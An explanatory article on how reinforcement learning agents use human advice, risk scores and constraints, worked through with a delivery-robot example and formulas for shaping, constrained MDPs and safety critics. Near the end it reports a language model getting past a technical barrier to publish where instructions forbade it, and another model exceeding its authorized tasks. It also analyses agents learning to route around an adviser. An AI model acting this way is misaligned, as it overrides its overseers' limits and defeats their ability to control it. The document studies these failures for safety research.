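# Human Guidance for Reinforcement Learning Agents: Risk Scores, Preferences and Requests for Help

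## How a learning agent works and how people inform it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by acting, observing what follows and adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical score. Researchers call the system the agent and everything outside its control the environment. In the basic version, the agent learns from the score alone. People often know things that the score omits, and many researchers have studied how they can pass that knowledge on to the agent. They can rate the danger of an action, say which of two behaviours they prefer, praise or correct what the agent has just done, or answer its questions. Researchers call this person a trainer, teacher, mentor, expert or annotator; the word "adviser" covers all of them.

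An advisory constraint is human information about what to avoid or prefer that influences an agent but that the agent can still act against. Telling a robot that the room behind a door is dangerous gives it an advisory constraint. Locking the door imposes a hard restriction, because the robot cannot go through it no matter what it has learned. "Advisory constraint" is a descriptive label rather than an established technical term. Most papers would call it advice, feedback or guidance, and they use those words inconsistently.

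### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Operations researchers developed it in the 1950s, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still defines it by the same five components: a set of states $S$ (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P$, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The transition function gives $P(s'|s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function assigns a number to each step. The agent observes the state, chooses an action, receives the reward and moves to the next state, then repeats the cycle. It chooses actions according to its policy, $\pi(a|s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

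"Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on the state more than on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

The agent tries to maximise its expected return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones discounted:

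$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so discounting favours speed (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). A task that ends by itself, such as a single delivery, does not need discounting ($\gamma = 1$). Researchers call one run of such a task an episode.

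What the agent learns then depends on the reward function. To get a robot out of a maze quickly, designers often give it −1 for every step before it escapes. The same textbook chapter warns against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture pieces and still lose the game. Leaving out a needed reward or penalty can do as much damage as adding a bad one, as in the example below.

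### A robot with two routes

A delivery robot earns 10 points for arriving and loses 1 point per step. At a junction it can take a short route of 4 steps, for a return of 6, or a long route of 8 steps, for a return of 2. The long route is dry, but the floor may be wet halfway along the short one, and a slip there does damage worth 20 points. The designers left slips out of the reward function, so a robot that slips and still arrives in 4 steps gets the full return of 6. The robot's sensors cannot distinguish wet floor from dry, but the adviser may know whether the floor is wet.

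Let $q$ be the probability of a slip on the short route. Counting the damage, the short route is worth $6 - 20q$ points, which equals the long route's 2 points when $q = 0.2$. When $q$ is lower, the short route is the better choice, and an adviser who warns the robot off it every day wastes up to 4 points per delivery.

The robot lacks both a penalty for slipping and a way to tell whether the floor is wet, and it needs both to choose well. Suppose the adviser tells it that the floor is wet but nobody changes the reward function. The robot still values the short route at 6, so the information makes no difference. Suppose instead that the designers add the 20-point penalty but the robot still can't see water. If the floor is wet one day in four and the robot slips on 40% of its wet-day trips, its average slip rate is 0.1 and the short route appears to be worth 4. The robot will take that route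 every day, even on wet days, when it is worth −2. Murphy calls a problem in which the agent sees only part of the true state a partially observable MDP, and notes that exact solutions are very hard to compute. A person who knows the hidden fact can spare the agent this computation by reporting the fact.

### Values, advantages and exploration

Most learning methods estimate how good a situation or a choice is. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage:

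$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes the advantage as the relative gain from an action over the average action taken in that state. At the robot's junction, by the robot's own reward function, $Q$ is 6 for the short route and 2 for the long one. If the robot picks by tossing a coin, $V$ is 4, and the advantages are +2 and −2. Once it has learned to take the short route every time, $V$ rises to 6, so the short route's advantage drops to 0 and the long route's to −4. The advantages changed because the policy changed, even though the routes stayed the same. This matters when treating human praise as a number, since people may praise an improvement and then stop once it has become routine.

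The robot does not start out with these values. In Q-learning, a common method, it corrects its estimate after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Say the robot's current estimate for the short route is 4. It takes one step, loses a point and reaches a place worth 7 (the 10 points less three more steps). The new evidence says $-1 + 7 = 6$, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the estimate moves halfway, to 5. Repetition brings it to 6. A slip enters the formula nowhere, so a robot that falls over on every second trip arrives at the same 6.

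To learn about actions it does not currently favour, the agent has to try them, which is called exploration. Using what it already knows is called exploitation. One simple rule picks a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and two routes, the robot takes the apparently worse one 5% of the time. Boltzmann exploration instead weights each action by the exponential of its estimated value divided by a "temperature". At a temperature of 1, if the routes' estimated values differ by 4 points, the robot takes the worse one about 2% of the time. Higher temperatures bring the two probabilities closer together. Under either rule, even a robot whose designers had remembered the penalty would have to slip repeatedly to learn how often it slips. This is probably the plainest practical reason to use human guidance in dangerous settings, since an adviser can tell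 the agent what it would otherwise have to learn through accidents.

### Keeping expected harm below a limit

Instead of folding harm into the reward, designers can account for it separately. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost function $c$ and a threshold $d$ to the MDP. In the division of labour that *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes, reward measures task performance and cost measures safety. The agent solves

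$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected cumulative reward and cost under policy $\pi$. The definition in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which refers readers to a 1999 monograph by Altman for the theory, allows several cost functions at once, each with its own limit. Costs have value functions as well: *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) defines a cost advantage $A_c = Q_c - V_c$ to match the one for reward. A learned estimate of $Q_c$, the future harm to expect from an action, is one form of what the safety literature calls a safety critic.

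On a wet day, the robot has a 40% chance of slipping on the short route, which gives an expected cost of 8. If $d$ is 4, always taking the short route breaks the limit, and always taking the long one gives a reward of only 2. The best policy chooses between them with equal probability, for an expected cost of exactly 4 and an expected reward of 4. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that uses neither chance nor memory. With constraints, randomising can help, but only a limited amount is needed. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* proves that if $M$ constraints can be met at all, some optimal policy needs at most $M$ more actions than a non-random one. The robot has one constraint and uses one extra action.

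A warehouse manager might well object to a robot that tosses a coin to decide whether to cross a wet floor. A CMDP can allow this because its constraint limits only the average cost. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises CMDPs because they usually permit some positive average cost, which does not fit a rule that certain states must never occur, and because the threshold often takes a lot of tuning. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tightens the requirement by bounding the remaining cost after every history that can actually arise. With a bound of 4, the coin toss fails, because a robot one step down the short route faces an expected cost of 8 regardless of how it got there.

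None of these formulations produces the cost function. Somebody has to supply the 20 points, or enough information for the agent to estimate them.

### What counts as advice

Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, try to clarify the terminology. They found that researchers use "advice" to mean suggested actions, rules, praise and occasionally demonstrations, and "feedback" to mean either an evaluation of an action or a correction of it. They define advice as any teaching signal that a person can communicate without performing the task, which excludes demonstrations.

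Human advice to a learning agent can be general or contextual. General advice does not depend on the agent's current situation, so the adviser can write it down before training starts. It includes if–then instructions and constraints on how the agent values its actions. In one method, the adviser writes rules such as "if this condition holds, prefer action *a* to action *b*", and the learning algorithm fits the value function to them. Contextual advice makes sense only in the situation in which the adviser gives it. It includes guidance on actions the agent has yet to take and feedback on actions it has taken. Evaluative feedback rates an action, for example with a button press, a number or the word "good". Corrective feedback also tells the agent what it should have done.

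| Signal | The robot's adviser | Place in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | writes "if the floor is wet, prefer the long route" before training | general advice |
| Instruction | says "take the long route" at the junction | guidance |
| Risk score | rates the short route 8 out of 10 for danger | general advice if on a map drawn up beforehand; guidance at the junction; feedback after the trip |
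| Preference | watches recordings of two trips and picks the safer | evaluative feedback |
| Praise or criticism | presses "bad" as the robot turns onto the short route | evaluative feedback |
| Correction | says "you should have gone the long way" | corrective feedback |
| Intervention | takes over the controls and steers | close to a corrective demonstration |
| Answer | replies "yes" when the robot asks if the floor is wet | depends on the question |

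Najar and Chetouani count preferences as evaluative feedback because the adviser is judging finished behaviour. To turn these comparisons into rewards, the agent needs a further assumption, commonly the Bradley-Terry model. Their scheme has no separate category for risk scores, interventions or answers. Interventions fit awkwardly because the scheme lists corrective demonstrations under feedback, although its definition of advice rules out performing the task.

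Giving guidance requires more knowledge than giving feedback. Somebody who has never seen the building can watch the robot fall and press "bad", but they need to know the long route exists to recommend it. Guidance can also carry more information. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that naming one action out of eight conveys three bits, while a right-or-wrong verdict conveys only one. They also asked twenty people without machine-learning experience to help an agent in a simulated task, ten by evaluating its actions and ten by recommending actions. Those who recommended actions were more accurate, gave more advice per episode and kept advising for longer. The sample is small, but the result goes against the assumption that people are best at giving the simplest signal.

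### What the agent has to work out

Whatever form a signal takes, the agent has to work out what it refers to, what it means and how much to trust it.

Contextual advice is the kind most likely to be ambiguous about what it refers to, because its meaning depends partly on the situation. If the adviser presses "bad" when the robot is two steps down the short route, she may be criticising the last step, the turn at the junction or the robot's speed. An instruction can be similarly unclear about which future situations it covers. "Take the long route" might apply only today or permanently, and Najar and Chetouani note that the agent has to infer how far to generalise, whereas the writer of a general rule can spell out the conditions.

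A robot can interpret the same button press in different ways, even when it records the press as a number. Suppose it records "bad" as −5. If it subtracts 5 from the short route's value when choosing, 6 becomes 1, and it takes the long route. Had it recorded −3, the result would be 3 and it would still take the short route, so the constraint is only advisory. If it instead treats −5 as reward, and the adviser presses the button on each of the four steps, the penalties add up to −20 and the route's return falls to −14. Adding to the reward can change which policy is best, except for additions of a special form that leave the best policy unchanged (a property called policy invariance). Najar and Chetouani distinguish advice that enters through the reward, the value function, the policy or the single decision.

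Designers can fix the meaning of each signal by hand, but that takes programming skill and stops advisers from using their own signals. Some systems therefore learn what signals mean, for instance from the rewards that tend to follow them. This would fail for the delivery robot because its reward function leaves out slips. Even if someone shouted "careful!" exactly when the floor was wet, the shout wouldn't predict reward, and the robot would learn to treat it as noise.

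The remaining question is how much the robot should trust a warning. Suppose it now counts the 20 points, and the floor is wet one day in four. The long route becomes the better choice when the chance of a slip passes 20%. Since the robot slips on 40% of wet-day trips, a warning has to raise its estimate that the floor is wet from 25% to above 50%. A warning from a cleaner who has just mopped the corridor should easily do so, but one from somebody who walked through an hour ago, or who warns the robot every morning as a precaution, may not.

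## The difference between advice and prohibition

When the adviser's "bad" becomes a −5, the number can change the delivery robot's route permanently, temporarily or not at all, depending on how the agent uses it. From strongest to weakest, people can influence an agent by blocking an action, limiting expected cost (as in a constrained MDP), adding a penalty to the reward, or biasing the agent's choice of action without changing the reward.

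Two tests separate advice from prohibition. The first is whether the agent can act against the signal. The second is whether the signal changes which of the policies open to the agent is optimal, meaning best by the numbers the agent trains on.

| Influence | The robot's case | Can the robot act against it? | Does it change the optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked action | a locked door on the short route | no | yes, from the short route to the long one |
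| Bound on expected cost | average damage of at most 4 points on wet days | on a single trip, but not on average | yes, from the short route to a coin toss |
| Penalty in the reward | 5 points off for turning onto the short route | yes | yes, if the penalty is above 4 |
| Bias on action choice | 5 points off the short route's value at the moment of choosing | yes | no, but the robot behaves differently while the bias lasts |

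The robot's own reward function gives the short route 6 and the long route 2, so a penalty on the short route has to exceed 4 to change the optimal policy. Even a penalty of a million will not keep a robot that explores at random off the short route altogether. A cost bound applies to the policy that training should end with, so the robot can still exceed the limit during training. Of the three methods, only the locked door works from the first trip.

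### Warnings that refund themselves

A penalty or bonus strong enough to change the optimal policy can change it for the worse. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) cites the case of an agent meant to learn to ride a bicycle to a goal. Its designers added a reward that seemed reasonable, but the agent learned to ride in a loop to collect it repeatedly.

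Researchers use the term reward shaping for extra rewards that are meant to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the bicycle problem. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which says roughly how promising the state looks. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then the discounted difference between the two potentials:

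$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose an episode passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second comes one step later, so discounting turns it into $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ terms cancel, and the same thing happens at every later step (mathematicians say that the sum telescopes). Only the two ends remain:

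$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k\,[\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't affect where it starts, so shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return, and the best policy is still the best. In a task that never ends, the $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ term goes to zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

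Suppose the robot's potential is −5 on every square of the short route and 0 everywhere else, with no discounting. The robot loses 5 points when it turns onto the short route and gets them back when it steps off at the delivery point, so its return is still 6. A loss of 500 points, or any other amount, would be refunded in the same way, so no potential-based warning can make the long route optimal, whereas an ordinary penalty of 4.01 can.

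The robot gets its 5 points back only because the potential returns to zero at the end of the episode. If the designers instead recorded which route the robot had taken and left the potential at −5 when it arrived by the short one, it would never recover those points. It would then switch to the long route, so the warning would have a lasting effect.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that only potential-based rewards are safe to add for all possible transition probabilities. Other rewards can still be safe in a particular problem. For example, a penalty of 3 isn't potential-based, but it doesn't change the robot's best policy. Researchers who assume more about the problem have since found wider classes of safe additions.

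A potential-based warning still affects the robot's behavior while it learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial action values equal the potentials, so the warning in effect sets the robot's initial estimates. Suppose all estimates start at 0 except those for squares on the short route, which start at −5. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first trip down the short route lowers the junction's estimate for that route from 0 to −3, while a first trip down the long route lowers its estimate only to −0.5. The robot then prefers the long route, which could spare it some early falls, until further exploration raises its estimate for the short route above its estimate for the long one.

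The guarantee does not determine how much shaping helps the agent during learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that this depends on the initial action values and the task's rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential function can make shaping more effective, although in the basic theory the constant should make no difference.

### Correct advice about a harm the reward omits

Policy invariance protects the agent from a bad adviser. If someone mistakenly warns the robot off a dry corridor, a potential-based warning delays it for a while and then wears off. But a correct warning on a wet day also wears off. The short route is then worth −2 counting the damage, while the robot's reward function assigns it 6, and shaping preserves the policy that is optimal under that reward function.

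Both outcomes follow from treating the reward function as the standard of success. Bahrpeyma states this assumption explicitly, saying that the agent trains on the shaped problem and the researcher evaluates it on the original one. Behboudian and colleagues define good advice as advice that one would expect to speed up learning, for example because it rewards optimal actions more often than others. By that definition, a truthful wet-floor warning is bad advice, because it steers the robot away from actions that are optimal under its reward function. The definition is reasonable when the reward is right and the adviser just knows a faster way to earn it. But under this definition, good safety advice often counts as bad, since people give such advice partly because they suspect that the reward is missing something.

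The designers could include the missing 20 points in the reward, and then the adviser would only have to tell the robot whether the floor is wet. This is the better fix when possible, but it requires the designers to have anticipated slips, and an adviser is most useful for harms nobody anticipated.

The history of one shaping method illustrates the dilemma. Few people can express advice as a potential function, so in 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that accepts any numerical advice and has the agent learn a potential from it during training. They believed that this preserved the optimal policy if the potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues showed that a zero start isn't enough, because the distortion at any moment depends on the current potential rather than the initial one. They tested this on a grid of four cells with an adviser who rewarded every move away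 from the goal. The agent never settled on the best policy, even when they raised its initial exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.5.

They then derived the missing correction, and with it the agent recovered from the bad adviser. But with a good adviser, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. The correction uses the latest potential, which by then is more negative than the values that shaped the earlier rewards, so it discourages the moves the adviser recommends.

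The uncorrected method has an advantage in the warehouse example. Its flaw is that it, in effect, permanently adds the long-run value of the advice to the value of the task. A warning worth −5 on the short route would therefore keep the robot off that route for good. This permanence makes the method fail when the adviser is mistaken, but a correct warning about a harm that the reward doesn't penalize would need it.

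Behboudian and colleagues' own proposal, policy invariant explicit shaping, moves the advice out of the reward altogether. The agent learns two sets of values, $Q$ from the task's reward and a second set, here $H$, from the advice. It chooses the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + \xi H(s,a),$$

where the weight $\xi$ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches 0. In their tests on a 20-by-20 grid and on balancing a pole on a cart, good advice sped up learning, and in the four-cell grid the agent also overcame the bad adviser.

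Suppose the delivery robot already knows its two routes, the advice gives the short route a score of −8, and the weight on the advice, $\xi$, starts at 1 and falls by 1/50 per delivery. The robot takes the long route while $6 - 8\xi$ is below 2, that is, while $\xi$ is above 0.5, which covers the first 25 deliveries. The two routes tie on the 26th, and from the 27th on the robot takes the short route, whether or not anyone has mopped up.

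The rate of fading also needs to suit the advice. In the four-cell grid, the weight reached zero after about 5 episodes for the bad adviser and about 50 for the good one. Behboudian and colleagues chose those settings knowing which adviser was which. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) objects that, under a fixed schedule, the agent may waste effort on bad advice and give too little to good advice.

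### Mixing advice into the choice of action

Advice can also act on the policy's probabilities. Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2018), in *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, built their method on policy gradient learning, which adjusts the policy directly and makes an action more probable when high returns have followed it. Such methods normally require the agent to act on exactly the probabilities its policy produces, so an adviser who overrides it from outside can wreck the learning. Plisnier and colleagues avoided this by making the advice an input to the neural network that computes the policy. The network multiplies the learned probabilities $\pi_L$ by the adviser's probabilities $\pi_H$ and rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

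$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\pi_L(a|s)\,\pi_H(a|s)}{\sum_b \pi_L(b|s)\,\pi_H(b|s)}$$

Suppose the robot has learned to take the short route with probability 0.9 and the long one with probability 0.1, and the adviser gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying the two numbers for each route gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Dividing by their sum, 0.26, gives the short route a probability of about 0.69. An adviser with no opinion gives both routes 0.5, which changes nothing. The same formula covers everything from a hint to a prohibition, because an adviser who gives the short route 0 reduces its probability to 0 and so blocks it.

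Advice has less effect as the agent becomes more certain. If the robot's learned probability for the short route rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the same advice lowers it only to 0.96. A robot whose reward doesn't account for slips will grow more certain of the short route with every delivery, even when it falls.

Plisnier and colleagues claim that their agent can ignore wrong advice even when the advice is deterministic, meaning that it leaves the agent no choice. The claim rests on a small example. In the first of two states, the agent can take 1 point or move to the second state, where one action gains 10 points and the other loses 10. The adviser wrongly forces the losing action in the second state. Q-learning values each state by the best action available there, so it still rates the second state at 10, moves there every time and loses 10 points. A policy gradient agent learns from the returns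 it gets, so it takes the 1 point and avoids the second state. So does Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates on the action the agent takes next.

The agent has learned to avoid the place where someone gives the order, rather than to ignore the order once given. It earns 1 point, when it could have earned 10 with good advice or none. It can do this only if there is another route. The agent can learn to avoid a correct order in the same way, when the order concerns a harm that the reward omits. If someone at the junction always sent the robot the long way, and a third corridor bypassed both the junction and the adviser, the robot might learn to use that corridor whether or not the floor was wet.

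Non-binding advice cannot change the agent's choice once the learned policy gives one action probability 1 and the rest 0, although an outright block still can. But if the learned probability is 0.99, wrong advice that gives that action 0.01 and the alternative 0.99 produces an even split. The agent is therefore immune to wrong advice only at the very end of learning, and only if it stops exploring.

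Plisnier and colleagues tested how fast an agent learns from an adviser who is right. They used a simulated adviser in a grid of 29 by 27 cells, divided into five rooms with doors one cell wide. The agent earned 100 points for reaching the far corner and lost 0.1 per step. In the first experiment, the adviser stepped in 5% of the time, about 1,000 times over 1,000 episodes, either to tell the agent which door to take or to rate its choice, with 0 for a right one and −5 for a wrong one. Telling the agent which door to take raised returns from the start. The ratings made no detectable difference early on and helped slightly towards the end. In a second experiment, 700 pieces of advice produced a marginally better policy than 10,000 punishments.

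These results are good evidence that an agent learns more per intervention from being told the right action than from being punished for the wrong one, at least when the adviser is reliable. They provide little evidence about the effect of bad advice, because Plisnier and colleagues define a probability that the adviser is wrong but report no results from varying it. Every piece of "advice" in these experiments also gave one action probability 1, so the agent had to comply, which by the first test makes the advice a prohibition lasting one decision.

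### Advice with a price for ignoring it

An older method lets the designer say how much it should cost the agent to disregard a rule. Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues (2005), in *Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression*, let people write rules for simulated footballers. One rule told a player within 15 metres of the goal, and with a wide enough angle past the goalkeeper, to prefer shooting to passing. The program turns such a rule into a constraint on the action values,

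$$Q_{\text{shoot}}(s) - Q_{\text{pass}}(s) \ge \beta - \zeta,$$

where $\beta$ is the margin by which shooting should win and $\zeta$, which cannot be negative, is the slack, or the amount by which the learned values may fall short. The learning algorithm looks for values that minimise a weighted sum of three things: the complexity of the model, its errors on the data from past games, and the slack. (The full version has further slack variables, which do the same job.)

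In the robot example, the advice might be that the long route should score at least 1 point more than the short one, but in the data it scores 4 points less. Leaving complexity aside, the algorithm can either accept a penalty for 5 points of slack or shift its estimates by 5 points and accept a penalty for the error. It follows the advice if the penalty per point is higher for slack than for error, and otherwise it follows the data. Unlike a block on an action, this advice can be violated for a penalty, so enough contrary evidence can override it.

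Maclin and colleagues also reduced the penalty for departing from the advice, multiplying it by $e^{-n/2500}$ after $n$ games. If this penalty starts at twice the penalty for misfitting the data, it becomes the smaller of the two after about 1,730 games. By the 25,000th game, where the experiments ended, it has fallen to less than 0.005% of its original level. Over ten runs with two attackers against a goalkeeper, players with preference rules earned more per game than players with no advice or with rules about the size of individual action values. They still led at the end, when the rules had almost no weight, so the advice had probably led them to experience they would otherwise have missed. Advice that is right about the reward can fade in this way without harm. But if a rule guards against a hazard that the reward omits, the data will never support the rule, and the player will follow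 the data instead as the penalty shrinks.

### Whether an agent should be able to override advice

The case for letting an agent override advice is that people are often wrong or out of date, and a mistaken prohibition loses a lot of reward. Suppose the floor on the robot's short route is wet one day in four, the robot slips on 40% of its wet-day trips there, and this time the damage counts in full. If the short route is locked, the robot earns 2 points per delivery and never finds out that the corridor is usually dry. If it has no advice and always takes the short route, it averages 4. If an adviser reports on the floor each day and is right 80% of the time, and the robot goes the long way whenever she says "wet", the average rises to 4.2. With an infallible adviser, it would be 5.

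These numbers depend heavily on how bad a slip is. If a slip does 200 points of damage instead of 20, the locked door still yields 2, but the 80% adviser yields only 0.6 and no advice yields −14. The lock is better than fallible daily advice only when a slip does more than 130 points of damage. The case for locking is stronger when no number of later successes can make up for a mistake.

The calculation also assumes that the robot follows every warning, and the main objection to overridable advice is that it won't. An agent overrides advice when its own estimates strongly contradict it. This is desirable when the reward is accurate and the agent has plenty of experience. But it also happens when the reward omits the harm, or when the harm is so rare that the agent hasn't encountered it yet, and people most need the agent to follow advice in those situations. All the fading methods share this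 weakness, because they make the agent follow advice most closely early in training and least closely once it is competent and, presumably, in use.

Designers can combine prohibition and advice by blocking the few actions whose worst outcomes they cannot accept and leaving the rest to advice. Directed Policy Gradient allows this by giving forbidden actions zero probability and the others moderate probabilities, and Plisnier and colleagues suggest that a backup policy could supply the override in place of a person. A safety critic can also block actions whose predicted harm is above a threshold. This approach seems right, but the block has to work, and somebody still has to decide which dangers to block, with the same incomplete foresight that left slips out of the reward.

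Recent accounts from developers suggest that neither part is secure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one of the company's language models, trained to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model published results somewhere its instructions had ruled out. The project it was working on had its own instructions, which called for publishing there, so this was partly a conflict between two pieces of advice. But the model also got past a technical barrier to do it, whereas earlier models had mostly stopped at such barriers. Whether a restriction is hard evidently depends on how capable and persistent the agent is, so a restriction that stopped one model may be only advisory for a later one.

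OpenAI paused access to the model and then strengthened both advice and prohibition. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so it trained them to remember better. It also added a monitor that watches the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI was assessing its own product, however, and did not publish the rates.

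In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in tests the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back for further instructions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it had also become less inclined to give up when a task was hard. The two findings may well be related, since OpenAI had already observed with its long-running model that persistence creates more opportunities for unwanted actions.

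## Human risk scores

An adviser who rates the delivery robot's short route 3 out of 10 for danger may be estimating the probability of a slip, the damage a slip would do, or the product of the two, which is the expected harm. She may also just be reporting how uneasy the route makes her. The robot has to interpret the rating in one of these ways before using it, and the interpretation can change which route it takes.

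Suppose the robot converts the rating to 0.3. A slip does 20 points of damage, so the long route is better only if the chance of a slip exceeds 0.2. If the score's meaning involves severity, assume that a score of 1 represents 100 points of damage. If the score doesn't give a probability, the robot uses its average slip rate of 0.1, because it can't see whether the floor is wet.

| What 0.3 means | Value of the short route | Choice |
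|---|---|---|
| a 30% chance of a slip | 6 − 0.3 × 20 = 0 | long |
| a slip would do 30 points of damage | 6 − 0.1 × 30 = 3 | short |
| an expected 30 points of damage | 6 − 30 = −24 | long |
| the adviser feels slightly uneasy | unknown until the robot learns what makes her uneasy | undecided |

If she meant severity and the robot assumes probability, it takes the long route and earns 1 point less per delivery than it could. If she meant probability and the robot assumes severity, it takes a route worth 0 instead of one worth 2. Dividing her scores by ten also assumes that a 6 means twice the danger of a 3, which may not be true.

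Researchers who collect risk ratings often don't define what the ratings mean. In *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk* (2025), 20 licensed drivers watched 113 clips of traffic while holding down a key from 1 ("no risk") to 5 ("high risk"), and the researchers encouraged them to answer quickly and by intuition. A 3 stood for "slight risk", which could mean an unlikely crash or a likely scrape. In *Research on a Driver's Perceived Risk Prediction Model Considering Traffic Scene Interaction* (2025), 42 people rated a 24-minute video from 0 to 4 after a reminder to pay attention to factors such as distance and speed. The reminder probably made their ratings depend more on those two factors, so anyone who uses such scores needs to know the instructions as well as the scale.

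People may also use the same scale differently in different situations. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) therefore rescales the moment-by-moment ratings using participants' separate ratings of the general danger of four traffic scenarios. This makes the scenarios comparable, but the common unit is still perceived danger rather than damage. The paper also adds up perceived risk over each clip as a measure of psychological burden, so ten seconds at a rating of 2 count the same as five seconds at 4. This total may suit a car that should keep its passengers comfortable, but it isn't a forecast of crashes.

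### From a label on one moment to a forecast

Almost anyone can see that the robot has fallen. It is harder to judge at the junction how likely a fall is. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, built a method on this difference. Their agent receives a label of 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in any other, and it learns to forecast the 1s. A classifier trained on those labels alone would only recognise falls that had already happened, so they trained a safety critic to look ahead, much as Q-learning does for reward. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use the same recursion:

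$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})]$$

Here $c_t$ is the label on the current state, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is a discount factor for harm, separate from the one for reward. If the current state is a failure, the second term is zero and the risk is 1. Otherwise, the risk is the discounted average risk at the next step.

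Take the short route on a wet day as a chain of three states: the junction, the wet patch and the fall. The robot falls from the wet patch with probability 0.4, and otherwise it delivers its parcel and the episode ends with no further risk. Working backwards with $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$:

- Fall: $c = 1$, so the risk is 1.
- Wet patch: $c = 0$, so the risk is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4.
- Junction, if the robot takes the short route: $c = 0$ and the next state is the wet patch, so the risk is 0.4.

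If there is no discounting and episodes end at the first failure, $Q_{\text{risk}}$ equals the probability that the agent will ever fail. Discounting lowers the score. At $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.7$, it is 0.28 at the wet patch and 0.196 at the junction. A robot that refuses any risk above 0.2 would then accept the short route at the junction and reject it one step later, when it is already in the water.

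The robot has to learn the 0.4 from its trips. Suppose all its estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and there is no discounting. The robot falls on its first trip, which raises the wet patch's estimate to 0.5 but leaves the junction's at 0, because the wet patch still scored 0 when the robot stepped onto it. On the second trip, the junction's estimate rises to 0.25. Information about a failure moves back about one step per visit, so a hazard at the end of a long corridor can take many trips to affect the estimate at the entrance.

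The forecast also depends on how the agent will behave later. If the critic learns from a robot that always rushes across the wet patch, it will rate the junction as dangerous even after the robot has learned to cross slowly. Srinivasan and colleagues worried that data from early, reckless versions of the agent would make the critic overestimate the risk. They therefore trained it on the behaviour of an agent that already avoids the actions the critic rates as too risky.

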